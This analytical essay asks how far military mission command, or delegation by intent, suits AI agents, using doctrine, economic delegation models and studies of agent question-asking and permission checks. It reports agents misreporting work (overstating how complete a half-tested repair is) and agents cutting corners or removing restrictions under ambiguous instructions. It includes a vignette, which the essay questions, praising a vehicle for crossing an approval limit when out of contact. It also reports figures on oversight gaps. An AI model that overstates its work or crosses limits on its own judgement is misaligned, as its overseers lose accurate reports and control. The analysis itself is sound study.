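# Mission command and AI agents: which parts of delegation by intent transfer and which do not

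## What is mission command, and why is it applied to AI agents?

Mission command is a way of running military operations in which superiors set the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates choose how to do it. For example, a battalion commander tells a company which road to close to the enemy and why the road matters. The company commander, who can see the ground, decides where the guns go. NATO has adopted mission command as its command philosophy. The armies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand teach it too, though Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues point out in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that Western militaries differ a good deal in how they apply it.

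Officers, managers and AI researchers now recommend mission command, or delegation by intent, for directing AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model with tools and memory that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Whoever gives it a task cannot foresee all of those steps and often isn't watching as it works. Military commanders have faced the same problem for two centuries, so it seems reasonable to borrow their method. Whether it suits AI agents depends on what made it work for commanders.

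### Origin and principles

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the method to the rebuilding of the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau wanted a way to command large armies over wide battlefields, and they realized that officers on the spot often knew more than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that a general who keeps stepping in takes over other people's work and gives himself more than he can finish. Prussian officers practised the method in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870 against Denmark, Austria and France, and the German drill regulations of 1888 made it official. In German it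 is called *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics".

The US Army publication ADP 6-0 defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Nearly all of its seven principles place obligations on both the commander and the subordinate.

| Principle | What it asks of the commander | What it asks of the subordinate |
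|---|---|---|
| Competence | Train people, keep assessing them, and delegate as far as their skill allows | Master the job through schooling, assignments and self-study |
| Mutual trust | Stand behind subordinates' decisions, share their hardships, and widen their authority as they prove themselves | Show skill, character and commitment over time |
| Shared understanding | Pass information down to the lowest level and invite frank disagreement | Learn the common doctrine and language, and speak up even against higher rank |
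| Commander's intent | Write it personally, keep it to a brief paragraph, and deliver it face to face where possible | Understand and remember the intent of the commander two levels up |
| Mission orders | State the result and its purpose, and leave out the method | Work out the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Train people to act without orders, and underwrite their good-faith mistakes in training | Follow the plan while it fits, depart from it when it no longer does, and report |
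| Risk acceptance | Weigh the risks, reduce what can be reduced, accept the rest, and avoid gambles | Manage the accepted risk and act decisively although the outcome is uncertain |

Mission command differs from ordinary delegation in its use of disciplined initiative, which means acting within the commander's intent, without new orders, when the situation changes. In the U.S. Army, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to exercise it. An officer considering a departure from the plan must judge whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If there is time, the officer first reports and recommends. If there is no time, or the radio is dead, the officer acts. An officer unsure whether to report first or seize a passing opportunity should act, so long as the action stays within the intent. Under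 the Army's 1941 field regulations, officers faced harsher censure for inaction than for an error of judgement.

Under mission command, the amount of control a commander keeps depends on the situation. Commanders closely control the landing phase of an air assault, which needs tight timing between many units, but leave far more to the leading units in a pursuit. The Army's considerations for setting the level of control include risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, and the unit's existing training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding. A unit therefore earns latitude, and a commander can take it back. The commander also remains solely responsible for what subordinates do with that latitude.

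### What an intent statement contains

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The American version may also list key tasks, which are things the force as a whole must do, each with its own reason attached. Australian doctrine adds the method in outline. Here is an invented example from a battalion commander:

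> Purpose: The brigade crosses the river at Harlen at dawn on Thursday. We keep the enemy's armoured reserve away from the crossing until the last vehicle is over.
>
> Key tasks: Close the eastern road, so that the reserve cannot reach Harlen in one march. Keep the road to the hospital open, because the townspeople have no other.
>
> End state: The brigade is across the river. The enemy reserve is still east of the ridge. Our companies are fit to move again by noon, and the hospital is working.

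The order then gives each company a task. Company A is to block the bridge at Corve by 4 a.m. to stop enemy armour from using the eastern road.

Suppose the company reaches Corve at three and finds that the bridge has already collapsed into the river. Its commander hears engines at a ford two kilometres north, and the radio is silent. If he followed only the task, the company would stay beside a useless bridge, but following the intent means moving to the ford. Under the same paragraph, the company may not crater the hospital road to slow the column, and it should not give chase beyond the ridge because it would then be unfit to move by noon. The paragraph needs only a few lines because the company commander supplies the rest, including many things that no battalion commander would think to write down.

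Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman an order of this kind in April 1864. He asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push into the interior, damaging the enemy's war resources on the way. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman and asked him to submit it. Six days later, Sherman wrote back with his plan and restated the aim in his own words. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Officers today split that reply into a confirmation brief, in which a subordinate restates the intent and the task right after receiving the order, and a later back-brief, in which the subordinate tells the commander how the unit will carry out the order.

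### How an AI agent receives a task

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) divides an agent into a model, the learned numbers that produce the reasoning, and the scaffolding around it, which consists of tools, memory and planning loops. The model receives the task as text, usually with standing instructions and a list of the tools the agent may use. It writes out a next step, such as a search or a command to run. Ordinary software executes the step and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes another step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, the agent hits a limit, or a person stops it. AI researchers use "principal" to mean the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts.

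*Management as AI superpower*, an essay by Ethan Mollick (2026) in One Useful Thing, shows how little instruction an agent can need. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a single prompt asking for an original adventure game in the style of the 1980s. It specified the look, required solvable puzzles and ten to fifteen minutes of play, and told the agent to finish without asking questions. The agent wrote the whole game and had the pictures made. After two more prompts, it tested the game and put it online.

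In military terms, Mollick gave the agent an end state and left the method open. He set almost no limits on its authority and told it to skip anything like a confirmation brief. He acknowledges that this was enough because nearly any decent game would have satisfied him. Delegation is harder when the principal has a specific result in mind.

### The case for the analogy

Every trade that delegates specific work has met that harder problem and produced its own paperwork for it. Mollick lists software developers' requirements documents, film directors' shot lists, architects' design documents and the US Marines' five-paragraph order, which covers situation, mission, execution, administration and command. He reports that they all work remarkably well as prompts because they are attempts to get what is in one person's head into another's actions, and they answer much the same questions. What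 is the goal, and why? Where does the delegated authority end? What does "done" look like, and what outputs should come back, at the end and along the way? What should the subordinate check before reporting that the work is finished? The invented order above answers the first three.

Mollick bases his claim that these formats work on his own observation, and he did not test them against plain prompts. His other evidence is a four-day class in which executive MBA students, few of whom had ever written code, built start-up prototypes with AI agents. He judged the results an order of magnitude further along than what students used to produce in a full semester. The class had no comparison group, and the tools alone could account for much of the improvement. His explanation, that the students did well because they already knew how to scope work and recognise a bad result, is plausible but unproven.

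Mollick offers a way to work out when delegating to AI saves time. Let *H* be the hours a person would need to do the task, *A* the hours spent on instructing the AI, waiting and checking, and *p* the chance that the result is good enough. Someone who tries the AI first, and does the task by hand if it fails, spends *A* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average and so saves *pH* − *A*. Mollick takes his numbers from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI work with that of experienced professionals. The tasks took people seven hours on average, and GPT-5.2, since overtaken by newer models, matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. That makes *pH* about five hours. Mollick estimates a saving of three hours, which leaves about two for *A*, including one for checking. Clearer orders raise *p*, and managers who can recognise good work reduce *A*.

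This calculation assumes that a failure only wastes time, which is true when the agent writes a report that someone reads before using it. A failure can do more harm when the agent sends a message, spends money or moves a vehicle before anyone has checked its decision. Mission command is meant for operations like these, where people act before anyone can review their decisions.

Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force writing in his own name, has those operations in mind. He objects to the Pentagon's habit of urging its people to "use" AI, because he thinks agents that pursue a mission within a commander's intent are subordinates to be commanded rather than tools to be used. In his view, once officers see agents this way, they will find out what each one can do, give it an intent that fits, and trust it according to how it performs when out of contact, as they already do with people.

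Agents' growing abilities support Nichols's case for mission command, because nobody supervises many hours of work line by line. In 2023, he writes, models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four minutes. They now have the same chance on tasks that take an expert more than sixteen hours, the longest that the research nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research measures reliably. But the individual task results behind that average are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore proposes certifying each agent for particular tasks, as armies certify units, and ignoring the average.

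His second practical argument is that an agent needs an intent to follow if it is to keep working after losing its connection. An agent that runs on a vendor's distant servers stops when an enemy or a contract dispute cuts the connection, but one on the unit's own hardware can continue. He proposes a year-long trial in which half a dozen officers each lead an agentic unit with ten humans. The units would start with intelligence and cyber work and would not use physical force.

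His only evidence so far comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run AI agents, now dozens of them, on graphics cards and small computers in his basement to find underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. He says he learned from this, through failure and refinement, that agents can receive intent. He doesn't report how often they followed it, and he admits that nobody audits him and that his basement work does not translate to combat. He also concedes that an agent does not become answerable for a task when it is given one, which is a large concession because his argument depends on treating agents as subordinates.

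Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, develop the analogy in the most detail. Much of the debate over military autonomy is about "meaningful human control", roughly the requirement that a human operator can oversee a system and step in. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant oversight needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes armies want autonomy. They would replace control with command, in which a human sets the intent and the bounds, and the machine acts freely within those bounds.

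In the fictional story used to make the argument, a soldier is badly wounded and air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes that trade speed against concealment. The commander picks the middle one and gives the order by voice: put concealment before speed, report if exposure to detection rises above the normal range, and "notify me with a recommendation" if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle briefs the mission, route and main constraints back to the commander and leaves. Dust on the track makes it easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the travel time, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives partway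 through the detour.

This matches the US Army's description of disciplined initiative, including the attempt to make contact first. The example also depends on the instruction "Notify me with a recommendation", which could mean "tell me and keep going" or "tell me and wait". A human driver might have asked which was meant. Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as a limit that the vehicle needs approval to cross, and they praise the vehicle for crossing it to serve the larger aim.

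Hepworth and colleagues use the vignette to rate whether principles of mission command apply to machines. Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment had found that risk acceptance applies, that mutual trust does not, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in part. Hepworth and colleagues raise all four partial ratings to "yes", though they reduce shared understanding to "functional confidence" and describe initiative as "functionally bounded". Mutual trust stays at "no" because the commander can have confidence in the vehicle, but the vehicle does not trust anybody. They also point to recent advances in AI, but their reasons for the new ratings come mostly from the vignette, where the vehicle shows good judgement because they wrote it that way. They acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding in such a team, which is hard to reconcile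 with a "yes" for shared understanding. The chapter is best read as a careful specification of what command by intent would require of a machine.

### Agents and the chain of command

Nichols cites a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as official support for his view. He reports that it orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". He argues that respect requires discretion, the ability to choose whether to follow a rule, and that tools have no discretion.

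The text supports less than he claims. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the phrase covers "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the rewrite was due within 90 days. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Elsewhere the White House requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, monitor it and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. On that reading, an AI system is subject to the chain of command but not part of it, and its "respect" is a property that engineers build and test.

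The organisation around these systems is changing faster than the theory. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would gather the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and needs authorisation from Congress. Creating a headquarters settles who owns the machines, but not whether anyone should direct them by intent.

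### A test for the analogy

The written part of mission command can clearly be applied to AI agents, because a purpose, an end state and limits of authority make a good prompt for the same reasons they make a good order. It is an open question whether everything that lets a commander give such an order and then lose contact with the subordinate also transfers. One way to judge this is to identify what job each feature of mission command does among people, and then what does that job when the subordinate is an AI agent.

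The fallen tree example shows why the second half of the question matters. A vehicle that crosses its limit in a radio dead zone may have weighed the limit correctly against the casualty's life, or it may give limits little weight whenever it gets no answer, and a single trip looks the same in both cases. A commander with the same doubt about a lieutenant can draw on years of common schooling and a service record, and knows that the lieutenant will have to account for the decision afterwards. For the vehicle, each of these may exist in some form, have a substitute, or be missing.

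## Does uncertainty justify delegating by intent to AI agents, as it does in war?

A commander who delegates accepts that a subordinate out of contact may misjudge a limit, because war is so uncertain that directing everything from headquarters would probably go worse. The U.S. Army quotes Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who wrote that a fog of uncertainty surrounds three quarters of the factors on which action in war is based. Friction, which usually appears alongside fog, is whatever makes simple tasks hard to carry out. In its doctrine, the Army concludes that commanders should allow for the unpredictable rather than try to impose perfect order on a battle.

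This rationale contains four premises:

- Subordinates see more. This is what the Prussian reformers had realized.
- Communication is slow or cut. Field regulations from 1905 already told American officers to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change while an order was on its way.
- Plans go stale. The enemy does something unexpected, a route becomes impassable, or units run through their supplies too fast.
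- The commander cannot make every decision. There are too many of them, and senior commanders should be spending their time on future operations.

All four conditions held at once on Moltke's battlefields, so nobody had much reason to consider them separately. There is reason to do so with AI agents, because an agent in an office meets only some of them.

### A drone out of contact and an agent in an office

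When the enemy jams the link to a reconnaissance drone following a supply column, no order can reach the drone, the column may leave the expected road, and the operator probably has other aircraft to watch. The premises fit this drone about as well as they fitted a cavalry patrol in 1870, and only the first needs a qualification. The drone's camera picks up trucks that headquarters can't see, but headquarters may know that a friendly convoy is due on the same road. A patrol leader would have heard about the convoy at the briefing, but the drone has that information only if somebody loaded it.

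Uncertainty in office work differs from uncertainty in war. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same person. One is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the end of the day. The other is building a checkout page and wants to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Unlike facts on a battlefield, these answers have to come from the person who set the tasks, who either knows them or has to decide them.

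Communication with an AI agent is also fast. The agent can message its principal and, if the principal is at their desk, get an answer in a minute. Plans still become outdated when tests fail or documentation turns out to be wrong, but the agent can report the problem immediately. Read literally, the 1905 regulation would give little reason to leave the method open under these conditions.

The fourth premise does hold in the office, and increasingly so. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Someone who delegates that much work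 cannot also make every decision it involves. For office agents, then, the argument from uncertainty rests mostly on the user's limited attention.

### What delegating costs

These considerations can be compared on one scale using a small economic model. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) applies it to investors and their financial advisers, but it works for officers too.

Suppose an enemy column will come out of a wood somewhere along one kilometre of road, with every point equally likely. A company should dig in exactly where the column emerges, at a point *x* between 0 and 1. If it digs in at point *a*, the loss is the squared error, (*a* − *x*)², so a mistake twice as large does four times the harm. The company commander can see *x* and the battalion commander can't. However, the company commander likes good cover, which lies further along the road, and would choose *x* +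 *b*. The preference gap, *b*, is the distance between what the principal and the subordinate would choose with the same information.

The battalion commander has three options:

- Decide blind. The best guess is the middle of the stretch. The average of (½ − *x*)² over all values of *x* is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- Delegate. The company always digs in at a distance *b* from the right place, so the loss is *b*².
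- Ask. The company commander reports *x* truthfully and the battalion commander gives the order. The error is zero, but the exchange costs *c* in time and attention.

Delegating beats deciding without information when *b*² is less than 1/12, that is, when *b* is below about 0.29. A battalion commander should therefore accept a subordinate who is 250 metres out every time, because guessing is worse. This is a simple version of the case for mission command, and it holds even when subordinates are surprisingly bad.

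Asking beats delegating when *c* is less than *b*². If the gap *b* is 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from deciding blind. If the gap is 0.2, the limit rises to 0.04. For the jammed drone, *c* is in effect infinite, and deciding blind means a fixed instruction written before launch, such as flying home when the link fails. An office agent's question usually goes in the other direction, because the agent asks what its principal wants and then carries on by itself. The same comparison applies, since asking still adds a loss of *c* and removes a loss of *b*².

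If the column could emerge anywhere along two kilometres, the loss from deciding blind would quadruple and the tolerable gap would double to 0.58, so greater uncertainty favours delegation. The accuracy of the subordinate's information also matters. Ottaviani considers an adviser whose information is right with probability *t* and otherwise worthless, and who cannot tell which. The loss from delegating becomes (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*², and the tolerable gap shrinks to 0.29 × *t*. To be worth trusting with the decision, a drone that reads the situation correctly half the time has to be twice as close to its commander's preferences as one that always reads it correctly.

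This argument assumes that the gap *b* between the agent's choices and its principal's stays fixed as uncertainty grows, which is doubtful. Two people who agree about ordinary cases can disagree badly about a strange one, and the same could be true of a person and an AI model. If *b* grows in proportion to the range of things that might happen, the range cancels out of the comparison and uncertainty is no longer a reason to delegate. Whether an agent's choices stay close to its principal's in unforeseen situations therefore matters more than how uncertain those situations are.

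### When the commander does not know the gap

So far the battalion commander has known *b*. Now suppose the commander doesn't know it, and it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The subordinate is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. The expected loss from delegating is still the average of *b*², which is 0.3² = 0.09, slightly more than the 0.083 from deciding blind. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because the company digs in only once and suffers the loss from whichever error it makes.

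How much a commander gains from knowing a subordinate's gap depends on how the gap varies among subordinates. Suppose three subordinates in four have no gap, and the fourth has a gap of 0.6 in either direction. The standard deviation is again 0.3, so a commander who can't tell them apart should keep the decision. A commander who can tell them apart delegates to the three with no gap, at no loss, and decides blind only with the fourth, for an average loss of about 0.021. That is a quarter of the loss without this knowledge, even though the subordinates are no better than before. Much of what an army does with its officers before a war, such as schooling them, rotating them and writing reports on them, can be seen as a way to gain this knowledge.

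A commander can still limit what the subordinate may choose. In Ottaviani's model, the commander does best against a known bias *b* by letting the subordinate choose freely up to 1 − *b*. If the commander knows the size of the bias but not its direction, the commander allows only the range from *b* to 1 − *b*. Either way, the loss falls from *b*² to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, as long as *b* is no more than 0.5. For example, if the subordinate has a bias of 0.3 in an unknown direction, the commander lets the company dig in anywhere between the 300-metre and 700-metre marks. The loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.083 if the commander decides without the subordinate's information.

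*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a Boston Fed paper, reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who can only guess at an agent's preferences. If large errors hurt the principal disproportionately, the best rule is a single cap on discretion for every agent, whatever the mix of preferences among them. This suggests that the limits in an intent statement matter more than the purpose it states, at least when the subordinate is a stranger.

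Software can enforce a limit on an AI agent by blocking its commands, whereas a battalion commander can forbid a company to cross a ridge but cannot make crossing impossible. This advantage depends on how well the software works, and a limit such as "Don't damage the customer relationship" is harder to define than a point 700 metres along a road.

### Why a subordinate might shade its answers

So far we have assumed that a subordinate reports truthfully when asked, but a biased subordinate has a reason not to. If the battalion commander always acts on the company commander's report, a company commander who sees the column at *x* will report *x* + *b* and get the position with good cover. The battalion commander will expect this and discount the report, and the company commander will expect the discount.

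In the solution that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, which Ottaviani reviews, only coarse reports are credible when both sides reason this way. With a gap of 0.1, the company commander can credibly say only whether *x* lies below or above 0.3. The battalion commander then sends the company to the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company commander who sees the column at exactly 0.3 wants to dig in at 0.4, which is equally far from both positions, and so has nothing to gain by misreporting. The average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.010 if the battalion commander had delegated to the same subordinate.

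| Preference gap *b* | Decide blind | Delegate freely | Delegate within limits | Ask a subordinate who shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Even though the last column leaves out any loss from the exchange itself, asking is still worse than delegating in every row where the report carries any information. The report carries none once the gap reaches 0.25. Wouter Dessein, whose work Ottaviani cites, showed that delegation is also better under much more general assumptions when the bias is small enough. Asking can be worse even though the commander keeps the right to overrule, because the subordinate knows this and makes the report vaguer.

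The ranking can reverse when the commander doesn't know the direction of the subordinate's bias. If biases of +*b* and −*b* are equally likely, Ottaviani finds an equilibrium in which the commander accepts moderate reports and moves extreme ones back to the edge of the allowed range. Asking for a report then works as well as delegating within limits and better than delegating freely.

This can apply even to an AI agent that isn't scheming. If training rewarded a coding model for finished tasks, the model may overstate how complete a half-tested repair is, whatever the internal cause. The equilibrium is less certain to carry over, because it assumes the subordinate works out how the commander will react. Shading matters when the agent reports on the situation and the principal decides. The principal has no reason to shade its answers when the agent asks what it wants, but the agent may never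 notice that it should ask.

### How often agents ask

Wen, Dong and colleagues tested this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) on research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They took questions from three existing test sets and removed the scope, the technical terms, the stated preferences or all of these. They scored each report against what the full question had asked for. With everything removed, scores fell by 26–65%, depending on the agent and the test set. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, asked for clarification in 13–18% of these runs. Two smaller agents built for research asked in at most 2%. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

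One question was about a drug, inhaled as a mist, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Wen and colleagues found no significant drop in how well the citations supported the claims. A reader would have received a sound, well-sourced report on a different question, which is an example of a preference gap in office work.

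When agents stated an assumption and carried on, as a good staff officer might, their reports lost more quality in three of the four conditions than reports from runs in which the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice large gaps in a request, which seems right. The low rates of asking partly reflect the study's design, because nothing in the instructions suggested that a request might be incomplete, and one of the three agents doesn't support a follow-up exchange.

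Missing limits may be worse than missing goals. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents given incomplete tasks, found that agents asked few questions when the constraints were unclear and complied with them less well. It advises users to state before delegating which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, and not to expect the agent to infer these boundaries from the goal. This advice fits poorly with command by intent, where the subordinate is supposed to infer a good deal from the goal. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, reports that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions when the instructions were ambiguous.

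Agents in everyday use ask more than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous. The reasons on each side show who was missing what:

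| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To fill in technical background or correct a mistake | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was overdoing the task | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
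| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

People most often interrupted the agent because they knew something it didn't or saw that it had got something wrong. In some of these cases, the agent presumably should have asked first. Changed requirements, the category in the table closest to a plan becoming outdated, account for one interruption in twenty. The agent's most common reason for stopping, to offer a choice between approaches, also leaves it some room to slant the decision, because it writes the options.

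These figures are limited because Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories, the product serves mostly software developers, and the data end in early 2026. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Agents in general are known to have trouble with timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that agents in the LHAW tests often asked at inappropriate points, and that one question at the second step of a long task can keep all the later work from being wasted.

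### What an answer costs

In the delegation model, whether an agent should ask a question depends on *c*, the burden of asking, as much as on *b*. When one person runs several agents, *c* is high and hard for an agent to observe, so agents should not simply ask more.

Wang and colleagues model this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period it can search the records for it, get on with work that doesn't depend on it, or put a question to a person who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

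*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two, 14%. Eventually another search isn't worth the agent's time, and it should ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer.

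The most important finding for delegation is that no rule based on each agent's own situation alone is optimal. Whether one agent should ask depends on what the other agents are waiting for, since every question delays the rest. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would hold each other up. Over 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of optimal on average and beat three common rules for when to ask by 18–31%. It depends on answers always being correct and on a central controller that sees every task. A company commander gets a rough version of the same information by listening to how busy everyone is on the battalion's radio net. An agent in its own window, with no view of the others, lacks this information unless somebody builds it in.

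People also may not answer an agent's requests correctly. Claude Code can ask permission before each action, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had an outside vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

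The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. People are more careful with larger questions, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A principal who gets fifty small questions may spend attention on all of them and answer the important one badly.

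Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast agents at once. Anthropic says people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Mission command is supposed to relieve this kind of overload, and here the analogy with war works well. Moltke complained about the general who keeps stepping in until he can no longer finish his own work, a problem that anyone supervising several agents at once would recognize.

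### Levels of control

Doctrine does not treat uncertainty alone as enough reason to delegate. The U.S. Army also has commanders weigh the enemy's strength and dispositions, the need to synchronise units, the rules of engagement and the constraints imposed by higher headquarters. They also consider the unit's training, cohesion and trust, which make delegation less risky and correspond in the model to the preference gap and how well the commander knows it.

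Users of AI agents adjust control too, but mostly according to their experience with the tool. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. If Anthropic is right, these users are practicing something like mission command, in which the commander supervises but doesn't approve every move.

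The resemblance is weaker in what triggers a change in control. An army tightens and loosens control from one phase of an operation to the next, whereas many users choose a setting once and leave it. Anthropic reports that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to let almost any command through. Since August, new sessions on most plans have by default used the automated check, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. This default is closer to the doctrine because control now varies with the action. It is also closer to the best arrangement in the delegation model, free choice within enforced limits, although the check still let through 11%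 of the planted dangerous commands.

### Does AI pull decisions back to headquarters?

AI could also undermine the case for mission command by reducing uncertainty. Software that merges drone video, intercepted signals and unit reports can give a headquarters a picture of the battle it never had before, so a general relies less on what the captain sees. Nichols and Hepworth and colleagues expect roughly the opposite, that AI will produce subordinates that can act alone when the communications link fails, allowing command to be decentralized further.

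Within its limits, the delegation model supports the first view. If better information halves the range of the commander's uncertainty, the loss from deciding at headquarters falls from 0.083 to 0.021, and the tolerable gap falls from 0.29 to 0.14. A subordinate with a gap of 0.2 was worth delegating to before and no longer is, even though the subordinate has not changed.

But headquarters has to receive the better picture and send orders back over links that the enemy will attack. The enemy also adapts to being watched. In a 2019 manual, the U.S. Army rejects the idea that machines or calculations could precisely control war, because each side keeps reacting to the other. The Army holds this view partly on faith, and the manual dates from 2019, but the point about opponents reacting to each other doesn't depend on the state of technology.

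Headquarters also depends on reports from below. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model a company whose division managers each know their own market and care mostly about their own results. In the model, a greater need for coordination makes the managers' reports to head office less informative and their communication with each other more informative. Leaving decisions with the divisions can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. The best argument for centralizing is that head office could use sensors to bypass the managers, which would weaken this result.

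Better information does not give a commander more time to make decisions, however, and office agents offer a rough test of how much that matters. A developer can read every file a coding agent opens and every command it runs. Yet developers are handing over longer tasks and approving fewer steps, which suggests that visibility alone does not lead people to take decisions back. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents built on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex.

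Coding is a low-risk setting for that test because developers can usually undo mistakes, and Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the sampled actions irreversible. Military commanders face far more irreversible decisions. Doctrine already lets them reserve certain decisions for themselves. With better information, they would probably reserve more of the grave ones and delegate the rest, especially those that must be made faster than people can make them.

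A headquarters might also hand the overflow of decisions to its own AI system. The commander would still be delegating them, although on an organisation chart this would look like centralization, with decisions made in one place by whoever has the best information. The commander would know no more about that system's preference gap than about a drone's.

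## Do AI agents grasp what human subordinates understand without being told?

An army begins to narrow the preference gap years before an officer receives an order. Officers go through the same schools, learn the same doctrine and serve in units where more experienced people correct them. When a commander gives them a short order, they tend to make similar assumptions about what it leaves out. An AI agent gets its assumptions elsewhere, and the better they match its principal's, the shorter its orders can safely be.

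### What a short order leaves out

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 statements of commander's intent. They ran from 21 to 484 words, and most were between 76 and 200. The invented statement for the crossing at Harlen has a little over 80 words.

Nobody could list in 80 words everything the company at Corve must not do. Its commander will not shoot prisoners to move faster, carry ammunition in an ambulance, take the neighbouring company's fuel, or report that the ford is blocked while a platoon is still on its way there. Officers learn the rules on prisoners and ambulances when they study the law of war, and they learn not to take fuel or make false reports by serving in a unit, where they see how such acts affect everyone else.

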